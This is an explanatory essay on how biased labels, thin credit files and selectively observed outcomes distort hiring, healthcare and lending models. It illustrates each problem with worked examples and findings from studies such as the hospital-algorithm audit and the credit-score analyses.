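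Enforcing demographic parity, or equal selection rates, would have made this worse. It would have cut Black patients' share of those above the automatic cutoff from 17.7% to 11.9%, their share of the sample. Their share above the cutoff was higher because they were sicker on average and the spending data partly reflected it. To estimate what their health warranted, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share to 46.5%.

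The researchers then trained new models that differed only in their label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% of scores when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up in the year. The model trained on chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive patients, since its top group accounted for 12.1% of all spending instead of 16.5%.

Doctors' discretion raised the share of Black patients much less than a different label would have. The patients actually enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions would have made the group 26.9% Black.

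Chicago Booth reports that the software's manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost with health. The new label reduced one measure of the bias by 86%. PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased* gives the reduction as 84%.

### Equal error rates on the wrong label

Error-rate parity can hide the same kind of problem. Suppose an employer wants a model to choose whom to promote from 100 men and 100 women, and half of each sex are good at their jobs. Supervisors mark down women who work part-time, so they rate all 50 good men as good but only 25 of the 50 good women. The data include working hours, so the model learns to score those part-time women like poor workers.

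| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Rated good | 50 | 25 |
| – of these, selected | 40 (80%) | 20 (80%) |
| Rated poor | 50 | 75 |
| – of these, selected | 10 (20%) | 15 (20%) |
| Actually good | 50 | 50 |
| – of these, selected | 40 (80%) | 25 (50%) |

The error rates are already equal when measured against the ratings, so a method that equalizes them changes nothing. A good woman still has a 50% chance of promotion, compared with 80% for a good man. The employer cannot fill in the last two rows of the table because it has only the ratings.

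This is consistent with Blum and Stangl's proof, which covers only random labeling errors. Here, working hours identify the women whom the supervisors underrated. Demographic parity does not depend on the label, so checking it would at least reveal that the model selected 50 men and 35 women. But the model still could not distinguish the underrated women from the poor workers, so some of the extra promotions would go to the wrong people.

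### When an extra input makes predictions worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) prove in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that when a label is biased, giving a model more information can worsen its predictions of the true outcome. Their main example is policing, where the label is a new arrest but the outcome of interest is criminal behavior. Of two people with the same arrest record, the one from the more heavily policed neighborhood has probably committed fewer offenses, because fewer offenses there lead to the same number of arrests. That person is nevertheless more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighborhood to the model's inputs therefore improves its predictions of arrests but can worsen its predictions of crime.

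The same thing can happen with performance ratings. Suppose one manager adds a point to everyone's rating and another adds nothing. Each has an employee who got a 4 last year and will keep the same manager. Performance tends to move halfway toward the average of 3 from one year to the next.

| | Lenient manager | Strict manager |
|---|---|---|
| Rating last year | 4 | 4 |
| Performance last year | 3 | 4 |
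| Expected performance next year | 3 | 3.5 |
| Expected rating next year | 4 | 3.5 |

A model given only last year's rating predicts 3.75 for both employees. If the employer adds the manager's name to the inputs, the model correctly predicts ratings of 4 and 3.5, and therefore ranks the weaker employee first. Measured against actual performance, the average squared error of its predictions rises from 0.31 to 0.50.

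A short formula, which follows from Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' proof, shows when this happens. Take people who are alike on all the other inputs. Let V be the variance of their predictions once the model has the extra input, and let C be the covariance between those predictions and the construct. The average squared error then changes by

V − 2C

With a perfect label, C equals V, so the error falls or stays the same. If C is negative, the error rises. In the example, V is 0.0625 and C is −0.0625, so the error rises by 0.19. The practical rule is to leave out an input if, with the other inputs held fixed, it correlates positively with the label and negatively with the construct, or the reverse. Extra inputs still help when the errors in the label are noise unrelated to the inputs.

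Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tested this on a synthetic version of the hospital data, with spending as the label. They compared a model that used 150 inputs with one that used only the 128 describing current health, which excluded past spending and demographics. At every program size they tried, the smaller model selected more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, and it selected more Black patients.

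Applying the rule takes knowledge that the data don't contain. An employer can calculate how an input correlates with ratings, but it has to judge how the input relates to performance. If it knows that a manager is lenient by exactly one point, subtracting that point from the manager's ratings before training is better than leaving out the manager's name.

### Checking what a model actually predicts

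Test records that share the training data's label cannot reveal what is wrong with it. To help developers find such faults, Guerdan and colleagues offer a causal framework, a diagram of how people's circumstances, earlier decisions, constructs and labels affect one another. It distinguishes five ways a label can mislead, illustrated here with hiring:

- **Measurement error.** The label differs systematically from the construct, as when supervisors underrate women.
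- **Intervention effects.** The decision changed the outcome. If a firm gave extra coaching to recruits who looked weak, their later ratings don't show how they would have done without it.
- **Selective labels.** The firm has outcomes only for the people it hired (see "Outcomes known only for people who were hired or approved").
- **Selection bias.** Earlier recruiters favored some kinds of applicants, so others are scarce in the records.
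- **Confounding.** Something unrecorded affected both the decision and the outcome, such as a charm that won over the interviewer and later the customers.

Measurement error can occur in any prediction task. The other four arise only when the decision affects the outcome, as it nearly always does in hiring and lending.

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a statistical test for one kind of failure, in which a model predicts something it shouldn't at least as well as what it should. Amazon's résumé model is among the cases that motivated it (see "Traces of group membership that remain in an application"). The tester chooses one or more acceptable outcomes and one unacceptable one, such as race. The test then has three steps:

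1. Convert the model's scores into probabilities for each outcome separately, using some of the data.
2. For each remaining person, measure how far each probability was from what actually happened, and rank the outcomes from best to worst predicted.
3. Check whether the unacceptable outcome ranks worse than the others more often than chance would explain.

Coston applied the test to a model that predicted law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and college grades. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, overall law school grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender but failed for race, which it predicted better than any of the acceptable outcomes for 91% of the students. A second version, trained against an adversary that predicted race, also failed.

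A failure is inconclusive by design, and it warrants particular caution here because white students made up 93% of the data. Suppose a model gave every student the same score. The first step would convert that score into a 93% probability of being white and a roughly 50% probability of above-median grades. The score would then "predict" race better than grades for every white student, and the model would fail the test, even though the score contains no information about anyone's race.

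Another of Coston's figures is more informative because it does not depend on how many students were white. Given one random white student and one random non-white student, the original model scored the white student higher 89% of the time. Given one student with above-median first-year grades and one with below-median grades, it scored the better student higher only 63% of the time. So the concern about the original model seems justified. The verdict on the adversarial version is harder to interpret, since the correlation between its scores and race was only 0.10, down from 0.39.

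A model can pass this test and still be unfair, because the acceptable outcomes may themselves be poor measures of the construct. For example, a model can predict a biased supervisor's ratings much better than it predicts sex while still underrating women. When a model keeps failing the test despite plenty of data, Coston recommends reconsidering the label and the task before adjusting the model.

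### Finding a better label

A wrong label can sometimes be fixed. In the hospital case, the diagnoses were already in the records, and using them nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-scoring patients without any fairness constraint. Employers may have similar options. A retailer could combine ratings with sales, returned goods and customer complaints. Each of these measures has faults, but probably not all the same ones. Guerdan and colleagues suggest training a model on one label and testing it against several others that experts consider reasonable. If the model does badly on most of them, the label it was trained on is suspect.

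When a good label is expensive, getting it for only some people may be enough. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest using a small sample with the true outcome to decide which inputs to include, even if the sample is too small to train a model on. An employer might pay trained assessors to watch 200 employees at work, without telling the assessors how those employees had been rated.

Sometimes there is no better label to find. People may disagree about what the label should measure, and data cannot settle the disagreement. One manager may think a good employee sells a lot, while another thinks a good employee trains others well. In other cases, the same unfair process has affected every available measure. Even sales figures, which look objective, reflect managers' preferences if managers give men the best territories. Other outcomes cannot be measured because they never happened, such as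 how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

An employer in that position can still find out how much depends on its assumptions. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues did this with 25,918 felony arrests for which nobody knew the true rate of reoffending. They simulated reoffending under different assumptions about neighborhoods and found that including the arrest location improved predictions under some assumptions and worsened them under others.

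Guerdan and colleagues also recommend a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, in which people imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and list the worries that remain. For example, an employer who could predict exactly how long each applicant would stay still wouldn't know which of them would be good at the job.

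## What a lender's records leave out

Lenders have less trouble choosing a label than employers do. A bank wants to know whether an applicant will repay, and it can see whether earlier borrowers did. Its inputs are weaker, because it often knows an applicant mainly through a credit file, which lists past debts and almost nothing else about the person.

### From a credit file to a score

In the United States, three private companies called credit bureaus collect lenders' reports on how customers are repaying their loans. A scoring company then converts each person's file into a number. The two best-known scores, FICO and VantageScore, rank people by the chance that they will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within two years.

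According to the industry's own account, reported by Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) in *Credit Scores*, payment history explains about 35% of the variation in scores, amounts owed 30%, the length of the credit history 15%, and new credit and the mix of loan types 10% each. The law bars scoring companies from using race, sex, marital status, salary or employer. The man whose depot is closing would therefore have the same score even if the bureau knew about the closure.

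Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, describe the usual scale, which amounts to

score = a + b × log(chance of repaying / chance of defaulting)

so that a fixed number of points always multiplies the odds of repayment by the same factor.

A short file makes this estimate less precise. Suppose that half of all borrowers are reliable and half are risky. On any one loan, a reliable borrower has a 5% chance of defaulting and a risky one has a 30% chance. Two reliable people apply for a loan. One has repaid ten loans, all of them in his file. The other has also repaid ten, but nine of those were in the country she moved from, and her American file shows only one. (The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Inclusion and Credit Access Policy Issues* lists the lack of an American credit history among the barriers that immigrants can face.)

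Of all borrowers with a single loan, 95% of the reliable ones and 70% of the risky ones will have repaid it. So among people whose files look like the newcomer's, the share who are reliable is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70) = 58%

and their average risk on the next loan is 0.58 × 5% + 0.42 × 30%, or 16%. Hardly any risky borrowers, about 3%, would have repaid ten loans in a row. The same calculation therefore gives the man a risk of 6%.

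| | One recorded loan | Ten recorded loans |
|---|---|---|
| True risk of a reliable borrower | 5% | 5% |
| Estimated risk if all loans were repaid | 16% | 6% |
| Estimated risk if one loan went bad | 26% | 12% |

If the scale adds 40 points each time the odds of repayment double, the man's and woman's scores are 60 points apart. A lender that accepts a default risk of up to 10% approves the man and refuses the woman. Her estimated risk is higher than that of a borrower who defaulted on one loan in ten.

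The 16% is the correct average for people with one clean loan, so the score is calibrated and the labels are true. A debiasing method could lower the estimate for every newcomer, but not for the reliable ones alone.

### Noisier scores for minority borrowers

Blattner and Nelson set out to measure how much this matters in the American mortgage market. They had credit reports on 50 million people and inferred race from names and addresses. A lender never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid (see "Outcomes known only for people who were hired or approved"), so they checked whether mortgage applicants later fell behind on other debts, such as car loans and credit cards.

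Their main measure of accuracy is how often a person who didn't default had a better score than a person who did. Guessing would get this right half the time. By this measure, VantageScore 3.0 was 7% less accurate for minority applicants than for others, and 9% less accurate for the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes. It was right 72% of the time when comparing people with one or two accounts, and 85% of the time when comparing people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts.

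To see what this does to lending, Blattner and Nelson modeled a lender that treats a score as a noisy signal. Leaving out the other information their lender has, its estimate of an applicant's creditworthiness is

estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × group average, with w = V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of true creditworthiness within the group and N is the variance of the noise. The noisier the score, the more the lender falls back on the average.

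They estimated that the standard deviation of the noise was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants, which makes N nearly five times as large. If V and N are equal for other applicants, w is 50% for them. With the same V, w is only 17% for minority applicants, so an excellent score changes the lender's opinion of them about a third as much.

Lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than 50% of other applicants. In a simulation where minority applicants' scores were as precise as everyone else's, their approval rate rose by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the gap. Nearly half of that gain came from people whom a fully informed lender would have approved. Low-income applicants gained only 0.8 points, partly because better information also identified some people whom lenders had been approving by mistake. These figures depend on a fairly stylized model, in which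 noise follows a bell curve and competing lenders just break even, so they are rough estimates.

Blattner and Nelson also tested whether the scoring method caused the gap in accuracy. They trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 facts from each file. They then tried training a separate model for each group and, in another test, weighting the records so that both groups counted equally. Neither change narrowed the gap much. Kamiran and Calders's reweighing goes further than this weighting because it also evens out the labels. But it would not add any loans to a short file either.

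Minority and low-income applicants more often had short files, past defaults, or only one kind of loan, and these differences accounted for roughly half of the accuracy gap. Most of the rest appeared among people with no default on record. Blattner and Nelson offer one explanation, which is that minority and low-income workers' earnings are more exposed to recessions, so more of their defaults result from events that happen after they apply. Their evidence for this is only suggestive, but if it is right, some of the noise comes from later events that no file could contain at the time of application.

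### What a better model can recover

Albanesi and Vamossy are more optimistic that the method can be improved. They trained a machine-learning model on a national sample of Experian credit files, using 79 facts of the kinds that scoring companies may use, and tested it on defaults two years later. When comparing a borrower who defaulted with one who didn't, the model ranked about 91% of pairs correctly, against 85% for a widely used commercial score.

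They then sorted borrowers into the industry's five risk categories, once by the commercial score and once by the model. The two methods gave different categories for 41% of borrowers, and for 70% of those the score placed in near prime, just below the middle category. The model's categories mostly matched later defaults better. Among borrowers the score rated subprime, 17% of those the model moved up to near prime later defaulted, compared with 48% of those it left in subprime. A lender that treats these two groups alike is overlooking information it already has.

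Compared with the commercial score, the model relied more on amounts owed (49% of the variation, against 30%) and less on the length of the credit history (8%, against 15%). Young, low-income and minority borrowers often have short histories, so most of them rose in the ranking. Accuracy also improved more for them than for others.

Albanesi and Vamossy present this as contradicting Blattner and Nelson, but the two studies made different comparisons. Blattner and Nelson varied how they trained their own models, which were about as accurate as the commercial score to begin with, and studied mortgage applicants. Albanesi and Vamossy compared a much more accurate model with a commercial score, for anyone with a credit file. Their result is good evidence that scoring companies don't use some of the information in thin files, but it doesn't show that thin files contain as much information as thick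 ones. A better model might take into account that the newcomer uses little of the credit on her card, but it can't use data on nine loans that her file doesn't contain.

A more accurate model does not always help disadvantaged groups. Albanesi and Vamossy discuss an earlier study by Fuster and colleagues, in which a more flexible model of mortgage default improved accuracy for every group but left Black and White Hispanic borrowers worse off relative to White and Asian borrowers.

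### The same score, different rates of repayment

Noise and thin files explain only part of the differences between groups. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked credit files to census and tax records for more than 25 million people, which gave them self-reported race and actual incomes. They found that 94% of Black Americans had a credit file by age 30, slightly more than in the population as a whole, and that Black 30-year-olds averaged 10 accounts, compared with 11 for White 30-year-olds. Yet in 2020 the average VantageScore 4.0 was 621 for Black people and 719 for White people.

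Most of that gap reflects missed payments. By age 30, 73% of Black people and 36% of White people had fallen at least 90 days behind on a bill or loan in the previous four years. The most common cause was unpaid household bills, such as phone and electricity, that had gone to debt collectors. Thin files are unlikely to be the main reason for the gap in the whole population, though they may still matter a good deal among mortgage applicants.

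Bakker and colleagues tested the score for bias in two ways, using people born between 1978 and 1985. They checked calibration by comparing people who had the same score in 2016 and counting how many fell 90 days behind in the next four years. They also ran a "balance" test, which compares the earlier scores of people who did not fall behind.

| | Fell behind, among people with a score of 650 | Average score of people who did not fall behind |
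|---|---|---|
| Black | 61% | 660 |
| Hispanic | 52% | 699 |
| White | 47% | 735 |
| Asian | 39% | 752 |

The calibration test suggests that the score is too generous to Black borrowers, because they fell behind more often than White borrowers with the same score. The balance test suggests that it is too harsh on them, because Black people who kept up with their debts had started with scores 75 points lower than White people who did the same. The pattern was similar for family background. At a score of 650, 54% of people whose parents were in the poorest fifth fell behind, compared with 43% of those whose parents were in the richest fifth.

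In *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Horwich (2026) reports a stricter version of the balance test, based on an earlier draft of the study. Among 25-year-olds with spotless records before and after that age, Black consumers still scored more than 30 points lower than White consumers.

Both results can be true because they concern different questions. A lender wants to know what to expect from someone with a given score, while a borrower who has always paid wants to know why her score is lower than that of others who have always paid. With repayment rates this different, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's proof shows that no score can satisfy both the lender and the borrower, and fixing one problem makes the other worse. Bakker and colleagues estimate that adding the information carried by race would widen the Black–White score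 gap from 100 points to about 130. Black borrowers who pay on time would then score even lower than they do now.

### Is the miscalibration a bias?

Bakker and colleagues contrast their calibration result with a 2024 version of Blattner and Nelson's study, which they say found no such bias among mortgage applicants. They suggest mortgage lenders may use extra information, or select applicants in ways that offset the score's errors.

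Part of the disagreement is about how to interpret different default rates among groups with the same score. Blattner and Nelson found this pattern in their 2021 version, but they argued, using simulations, that noise alone can produce it even if the score is not tilted toward anyone. The formula for the lender's estimate shows why. Suppose one group's true average is 720 and another's is 620, and w, the weight on the score, is 50% for both. People with a score of 650 then have an average true creditworthiness of 685 in the first group and 635 in the second. The same score therefore tends to understate creditworthiness in the first group and overstate it in the second, and a score that ignores group membership cannot adjust for this.

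On this reading, the miscalibration results from missing information about individuals. Consistent with this, Bakker and colleagues found the same pattern when they built their own predictor from credit-file data, so they attribute it to the contents of the files and not to VantageScore's formula.

VantageScore's owners had earlier reported no racial bias in the same score, using the racial makeup of ZIP codes because they did not know each person's race. Bakker and colleagues got the same result when they repeated that analysis, but found that it came mainly from using ZIP codes. Any lender that plans to debias a model with guessed group labels faces a similar risk, since errors in the guesses can hide the difference it wants to correct.

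### How little income and wealth explain

The obvious facts to add to a credit file are income and savings. Bakker and colleagues found that people who ranked one percentile higher in income in their twenties were 0.35 percentage points less likely to fall seriously behind. The average Black–White difference in income rank was about 16 percentiles, so income accounts for about

0.35 × 16 = 5.6 points

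of a 37-point gap in repayment, or 15%. Tracking each person's income year by year raised this to 19%. Adding detailed data on wealth, for a much smaller sample, raised it to 33%. Across all the groups they compared, they put the share explained by income and wealth at no more than 10–35%. These are probably upper limits, because people with higher incomes tend to have other advantages that also help them repay.

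Childhood seems to matter more. Bakker and colleagues compared children who moved between counties at different ages and estimated that at least half of the differences in repayment between hometowns come from the effect of growing up in them. Parents' credit scores accounted for 37% of the Black–White gap. A lender could improve its predictions by using a borrower's hometown or her parents' credit scores, but few people would think it fair to charge her more because of either.

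Help from family and friends is another possible explanation, and the car-loan applicant's file does not record it. In a survey of 702 Black and White Americans aged 22 to 30, Black respondents were 11 percentage points more likely to have missed a payment in the past year than White respondents with similar education and backgrounds. The difference fell to 2 points after the researchers took into account how much respondents could borrow from people they knew, how much they gave, and how often others asked them for help. The survey was small and cannot establish cause, and Bakker and colleagues doubt that such support fully explains the gap.

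### A lending model that ignores race and sex

An audit of a large American online lender shows how these omissions affect what borrowers pay. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studied 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019. The lender approved and priced them automatically, using traditional and less traditional data but not race or sex. For the audit, the lender estimated race from surnames and addresses, and sex from first names.

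One test of fair pricing compares a lender's profits across groups. If a lender judges risk accurately and sets interest rates to match, it should earn about the same return on every group. A higher return on one group suggests that the lender charged those borrowers too much for their risk. Comparing default rates would be less informative, because a lender can price every loan correctly and still see more defaults in a group with more high-risk borrowers.

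| Borrowers | Annual return to the lender |
|---|---|
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3–8.8% |
| Black | 7.7% |
| Women | 9.1% |
| Men | 8.3% |

So Black borrowers and men got relatively cheap loans for their risk, and women got relatively expensive ones. Coots and colleagues found that this was not because the lender had deliberately accepted lower returns on safer borrowers, since its target returns for Black borrowers and for men were among the highest. Differences in how people shopped for loans did not seem to explain the results either.

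The most likely cause was miscalibration. The lender withheld its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a substitute on the same inputs, without race or sex. This model understated the default risk of Black borrowers and slightly overstated that of women. To check the lender's actual system, they compared borrowers who paid the same interest rate. Among these borrowers, Black people defaulted more often than White people, and women less often than men.

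Adding race and sex to the model removed the miscalibration. If the lender used this model, approval rates would fall by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and 0.5 points for men, and rise by 1.5 points for women. Average interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men.

Correcting this model's errors would therefore hurt Black applicants as a group. A debiasing method designed to equalize approval rates would instead raise their rate wherever it was lower, so telling the lender to "remove the bias" doesn't specify which of these to do.

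The corrected model would also be little better at telling individual borrowers apart. The blind model ranked 66.5% of pairs of borrowers correctly, and the model with race and sex 66.7%, a difference well within the margin of error. Adding race and sex corrected the group averages but did almost nothing to separate good risks from bad ones within a group. Coots and colleagues suggest that unequal access to informal financial support might be one reason for the miscalibration. If so, the corrected model would use race as a proxy for that support, much as the bank does in Kamiran and Calders's mortgage example. A Black borrower whose sister would cover his rent would pay more because other Black borrowers tend to have less support.

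The audit also misses some discrimination, because its profit-based test covers the price of loans but not access to them. A lender that refused creditworthy Black applicants at random and priced loans fairly for the rest would pass.

### The legal limits on using group membership

A lender in the United States could not simply adopt the corrected model. Coots and colleagues describe two kinds of discrimination that courts have recognized under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act. Disparate treatment means intentionally basing a decision on a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but produces a significant disparity, unless the lender can justify the rule by its relevance to creditworthiness.

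On their reading, using a model that includes race and sex is disparate treatment, even if it makes prices match risk more closely. Using a model that leaves them out could count as disparate impact, because women pay more under it than their risk warrants. The lender may face a complaint about the overcharge even though the most direct way to correct it is illegal.

Federal policy has been moving away from disparate impact. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give such cases low priority, which reduces the pressure on lenders to look for this kind of error, but it did not make race or sex a permissible input.

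The same rules limit debiasing, because most methods require data on each person's group, at least during training. Outside mortgages, a lender usually has to guess the group from names and addresses, as the audited platform did.

### Adding to the record

Lenders can also look for better inputs, such as cash-flow data, the record of money entering and leaving a bank account. This can show that someone pays the rent and the phone bill on time. Credit files usually miss this, since a phone bill tends to appear in them only after it has gone unpaid. Many young people's first negative entries come from household bills, so recording on-time payments as well as missed ones might help many of them.

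The evidence on other kinds of extra data is mixed. Blattner and Nelson added records of payday loans, which are small, expensive loans that ordinary credit files often omit, and the gap in accuracy between groups did not shrink. But in their simulated mortgage market, when lenders saw only the credit score and not the other facts they already collect, such as the size of the down payment, they turned down creditworthy minority and low-income applicants more often, relative to other applicants. The online lender in the audit also used non-traditional data, and its prices still didn't match risk equally well for all groups.

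How much new data would help depends largely on whether they contain the missing fact. A bank statement would show the sister's help if she had transferred money to her brother's account, but not if she had paid his landlord directly. Either way, it could not show whether she would help again. It would show nothing about the depot until the wages stopped. The newcomer's case is easier. If the lender could obtain and trust the records of her nine loans abroad, its estimate of her risk would fall from 16% to 6%, and it would approve her without changing its estimate for any other newcomer.

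## Outcomes known only for people who were hired or approved

If the bank refuses the newcomer, it never learns that she would have repaid. It has her application but no outcome, so it can't use her case to correct its view of people with one recorded loan. An employer finds out how its recruits perform, but not how the people it rejected would have done. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels, because they exist only for people whom an earlier decision selected.

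Because a lender learns outcomes only for the people it approves, it can much more easily notice wrong approvals than wrong refusals. It sees when a borrower defaults and can tighten its rules, but it doesn't see whether someone it refused would have repaid.

### What 400 missing outcomes could hide

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. The lender approves 600 of them, and 60 of those default. If none of the 400 refused applicants would have defaulted, the default rate for all 1,000 is 60 / 1,000, or 6%. If all 400 would have defaulted, it is 460 / 1,000, or 46%. The range would be just as wide with a million applicants if the lender refused the same share of them, because the width of the range equals that share.

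Both ends of that range are far-fetched, but narrowing it takes an assumption. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, limits how far the odds of default among refused applicants can differ from the odds among approved applicants with the same file. If all 1,000 files look alike, the limits work out like this:

| Assumption about refused applicants | Their default rate | Default rate of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
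| None | 0–100% | 6–46% |
| Odds within a factor of 3 of approved applicants' | 4–25% | 7–16% |
| Odds within a factor of 2 | 5–18% | 8–13% |
| Same odds | 10% | 10% |

Nothing in the lender's records shows which row is right.

Measures of fairness have the same problem. The lender knows that 540 approved borrowers repaid, but between 0 and 400 refused applicants would have repaid too, so it approved between 57% and 100% of the applicants who would repay. Error-rate parity requires this share to be equal across groups. If the lender calculates the share from approved borrowers only, the result is 100% for every group, however the lender treated them. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that for this and two other measures, a gap of zero among accepted people doesn't guarantee a gap of zero among all applicants. Demographic parity doesn't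 have this problem because it doesn't depend on outcomes.

### Applicants with no approved counterpart

Weights can sometimes fill the gap. If a lender approved one in four applicants with a certain kind of file, it can count each of those borrowers four times, so that they also stand in for the three it refused. In general, the weight is

1 / (share of applicants with that file whom the lender approved)

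If the share is zero, the formula fails, and there is no borrower to give the weight to. Reweighing has the same limit because it, too, only changes how much existing records count.

LendingClub, an American online lender, has published data on the applications it declined as well as the loans it made. Mansouri assembled 390,644 applications from 2012, of which only 53,367 had led to loans with known outcomes. In 180,903 of the applications (46%), the applicant's recorded credit score was below LendingClub's minimum of 660, and none of those people got a loan. The minimum was still in place in 2014. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reports that LendingClub funded 223,102 of 1,839,397 applications that year, and that the lowest score among the funded applications was 662.

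Reweighting data on borrowers who score 700 cannot show how people who score 600 would repay. An analyst can extend the trend above 660 to lower scores, as Mansouri did, but the estimate depends on the trend continuing.

Measuring errors among borrowers or among all applicants can change which model looks best. Mansouri compared three models by their average squared error on the worst 5% of predictions. Among borrowers, a model that counted defaults double during training did best, with an average of 0.66. Mansouri then estimated the errors for all applicants, assuming that refused people would default as often as borrowers with the same file. By this estimate, the same model did worst, with 0.81, while the best model had 0.73.

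### Reject inference

Lenders have long estimated how refused applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. In a simple version, the lender trains a model on approved borrowers, uses it to predict outcomes for the refused applicants, adds those predictions to the data as if they were real outcomes, and retrains the model.

Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025) note in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* that traditional methods often assume that refused applicants' behavior can be extrapolated from that of accepted ones. Usually this means assuming that people with the same file default at the same rate whether or not the lender approved them. That would be true if the lender had based its decisions only on the file. If a loan officer also met the applicants and turned down those who seemed evasive, the refused applicants may be riskier than their files suggest, but they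 may be safer if the officer was prejudiced.

Even if the assumption holds, a flexible model trained on approved borrowers would already give the right risk for every kind of file that the lender had sometimes approved. The simple version, which adds the model's own predictions to the data, therefore adds no new information.

Evidence that reject inference helps is limited. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) cites a 2004 study by Crook and Banasik, who tested the assumption on credit data and found that it held only under narrow conditions. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) had a better test than most because it used outcomes from a randomized trial that represented the true population of borrowers. It found "modest potential" for improving scores. Correcting the way a lender evaluates its model looked more promising and raised profit by about 8% when the researchers used it to decide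 how many applicants to accept.

### What a German bank's data could not show

More ambitious methods allow for the possibility that approved and refused applicants with the same file differ in how likely they are to repay. These methods usually need a shadow variable, which is a recorded characteristic that predicts repayment but that the lender ignored. If approved and refused applicants with otherwise identical files differ in this characteristic, the difference must come from how well the two groups would repay, because the lender didn't use the characteristic itself.

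Bücker co-wrote a 2013 study of this kind and later reanalyzed it. A German bank had received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and used 13 characteristics to decide which to accept. It accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. The original study used the number of months at the current address as its shadow variable because this seemed to have no influence on acceptance.

It had almost no relation to repayment either. Its power to predict default was 0.33, on a scale where Bücker required at least 10. None of the other characteristics was suitable. Four of the 13, including this one, had no detectable influence on acceptance, and none of the four scored above 3.0. Only the credit bureau score passed the threshold, at 16.8, but the bank had relied on it heavily in deciding whom to accept.

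The original study estimated that the odds of acceptance were 939 times higher for a good risk than for a bad one with the same file. Bücker's 95% range for this figure runs from 1.6 to about 630,000, with a warning that the range has not been proven to contain the true value 95% of the time.

Bücker also proves that this result was not a coincidence. If a lender ranks applicants by the best score it can build for predicting default, any characteristic that would improve the score is already in it, and so affects who gets a loan. The exceptions are characteristics whose effect on default the lender's formula cannot express. For instance, a formula in which the score can only rise or fall at a constant rate as a characteristic increases would miss a risk that is high at both extremes and low in the middle.

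Weighting worked badly on these data too. The bank accepted 63.4% of existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones, so one accepted borrower had to represent 307 applicants. Leaving out new customers reduced the largest weight to 50, but their missing outcomes matter most.

### Retraining on one's own approvals

Banks retrain their models as new outcomes come in, and selective labels can make the retraining look more successful than it is. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025), in *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, simulated this process with three loan datasets from Taiwan, China and the United States, in which every outcome was known. The simulated bank started with a random sample of customers. It then approved only the new applicants its model predicted would repay, added them to the data and retrained. For comparison, a second model was trained on everyone's outcomes.

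In almost every setup, the bank's model became less accurate, but its recall, the share of reliable people it correctly identifies, rose steadily. To see why, suppose each batch has 100 reliable applicants and the model always identifies 70 of them. In the first batch, the bank sees all 100. In the second, it approves 70 and the other 30 drop out of the data, so the recorded share is now 140 of 170, or 82%. After a third batch, it is 210 of 240, or 88%.

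Reject inference may not fix this. Bücker cites a 2026 follow-up in which Scarone and Baeza-Yates found that such methods can raise accuracy during repeated retraining while recall collapses. Accuracy is a weak test when most borrowers repay, because a model that approved everyone would be right most of the time.

Retraining does not necessarily produce a good model either. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that a model retrained only on accepted people can settle arbitrarily far from the model that training on everyone's outcomes would produce, even if the decisions do not affect how people behave.

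### Residual unfairness

Debiasing methods that equalize error rates require known outcomes, so developers usually apply them only to people whose outcomes are known. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) show that the adjusted model can still be unfair across the full population of applicants. Under certain conditions, it harms the same group that the earlier decisions harmed.

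In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 100 reliable applicants, 60 with strong files and 40 with weak ones. The old lender approved all 100 in group A. In group B, it approved all 60 with strong files but only 10 of the 40 with weak ones. A new model approves every applicant with a strong file and refuses every applicant with a weak one, regardless of group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
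| Reliable applicants with known outcomes | 100 | 70 |
| – of these, approved by the new model | 60 (60%) | 60 (86%) |
| – approved after the correction | 86 (86%) | 60 (86%) |
| All reliable applicants | 100 | 100 |
| – approved by the new model | 60 (60%) | 60 (60%) |
| – approved after the correction | 86 (86%) | 60 (60%) |

The model treats the two groups alike, but it looks harsher on group A because most of the people in group B whom it would wrongly refuse are missing from the data. A developer who wants equal rates could have it approve 26 of the 40 weak files in group A. That would make the model look fair, but a reliable applicant in group B would then have a much worse chance of approval than one in group A.

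Kallus and Zhou found a milder version of this in a simulation of 100,000 loan applicants. The usual correction set the other group's cutoff higher than the full data would have justified, whatever cutoff the lender chose for the favored group. Blum and Stangl's more hopeful proof doesn't apply to the example above, because good cases there don't go missing at random.

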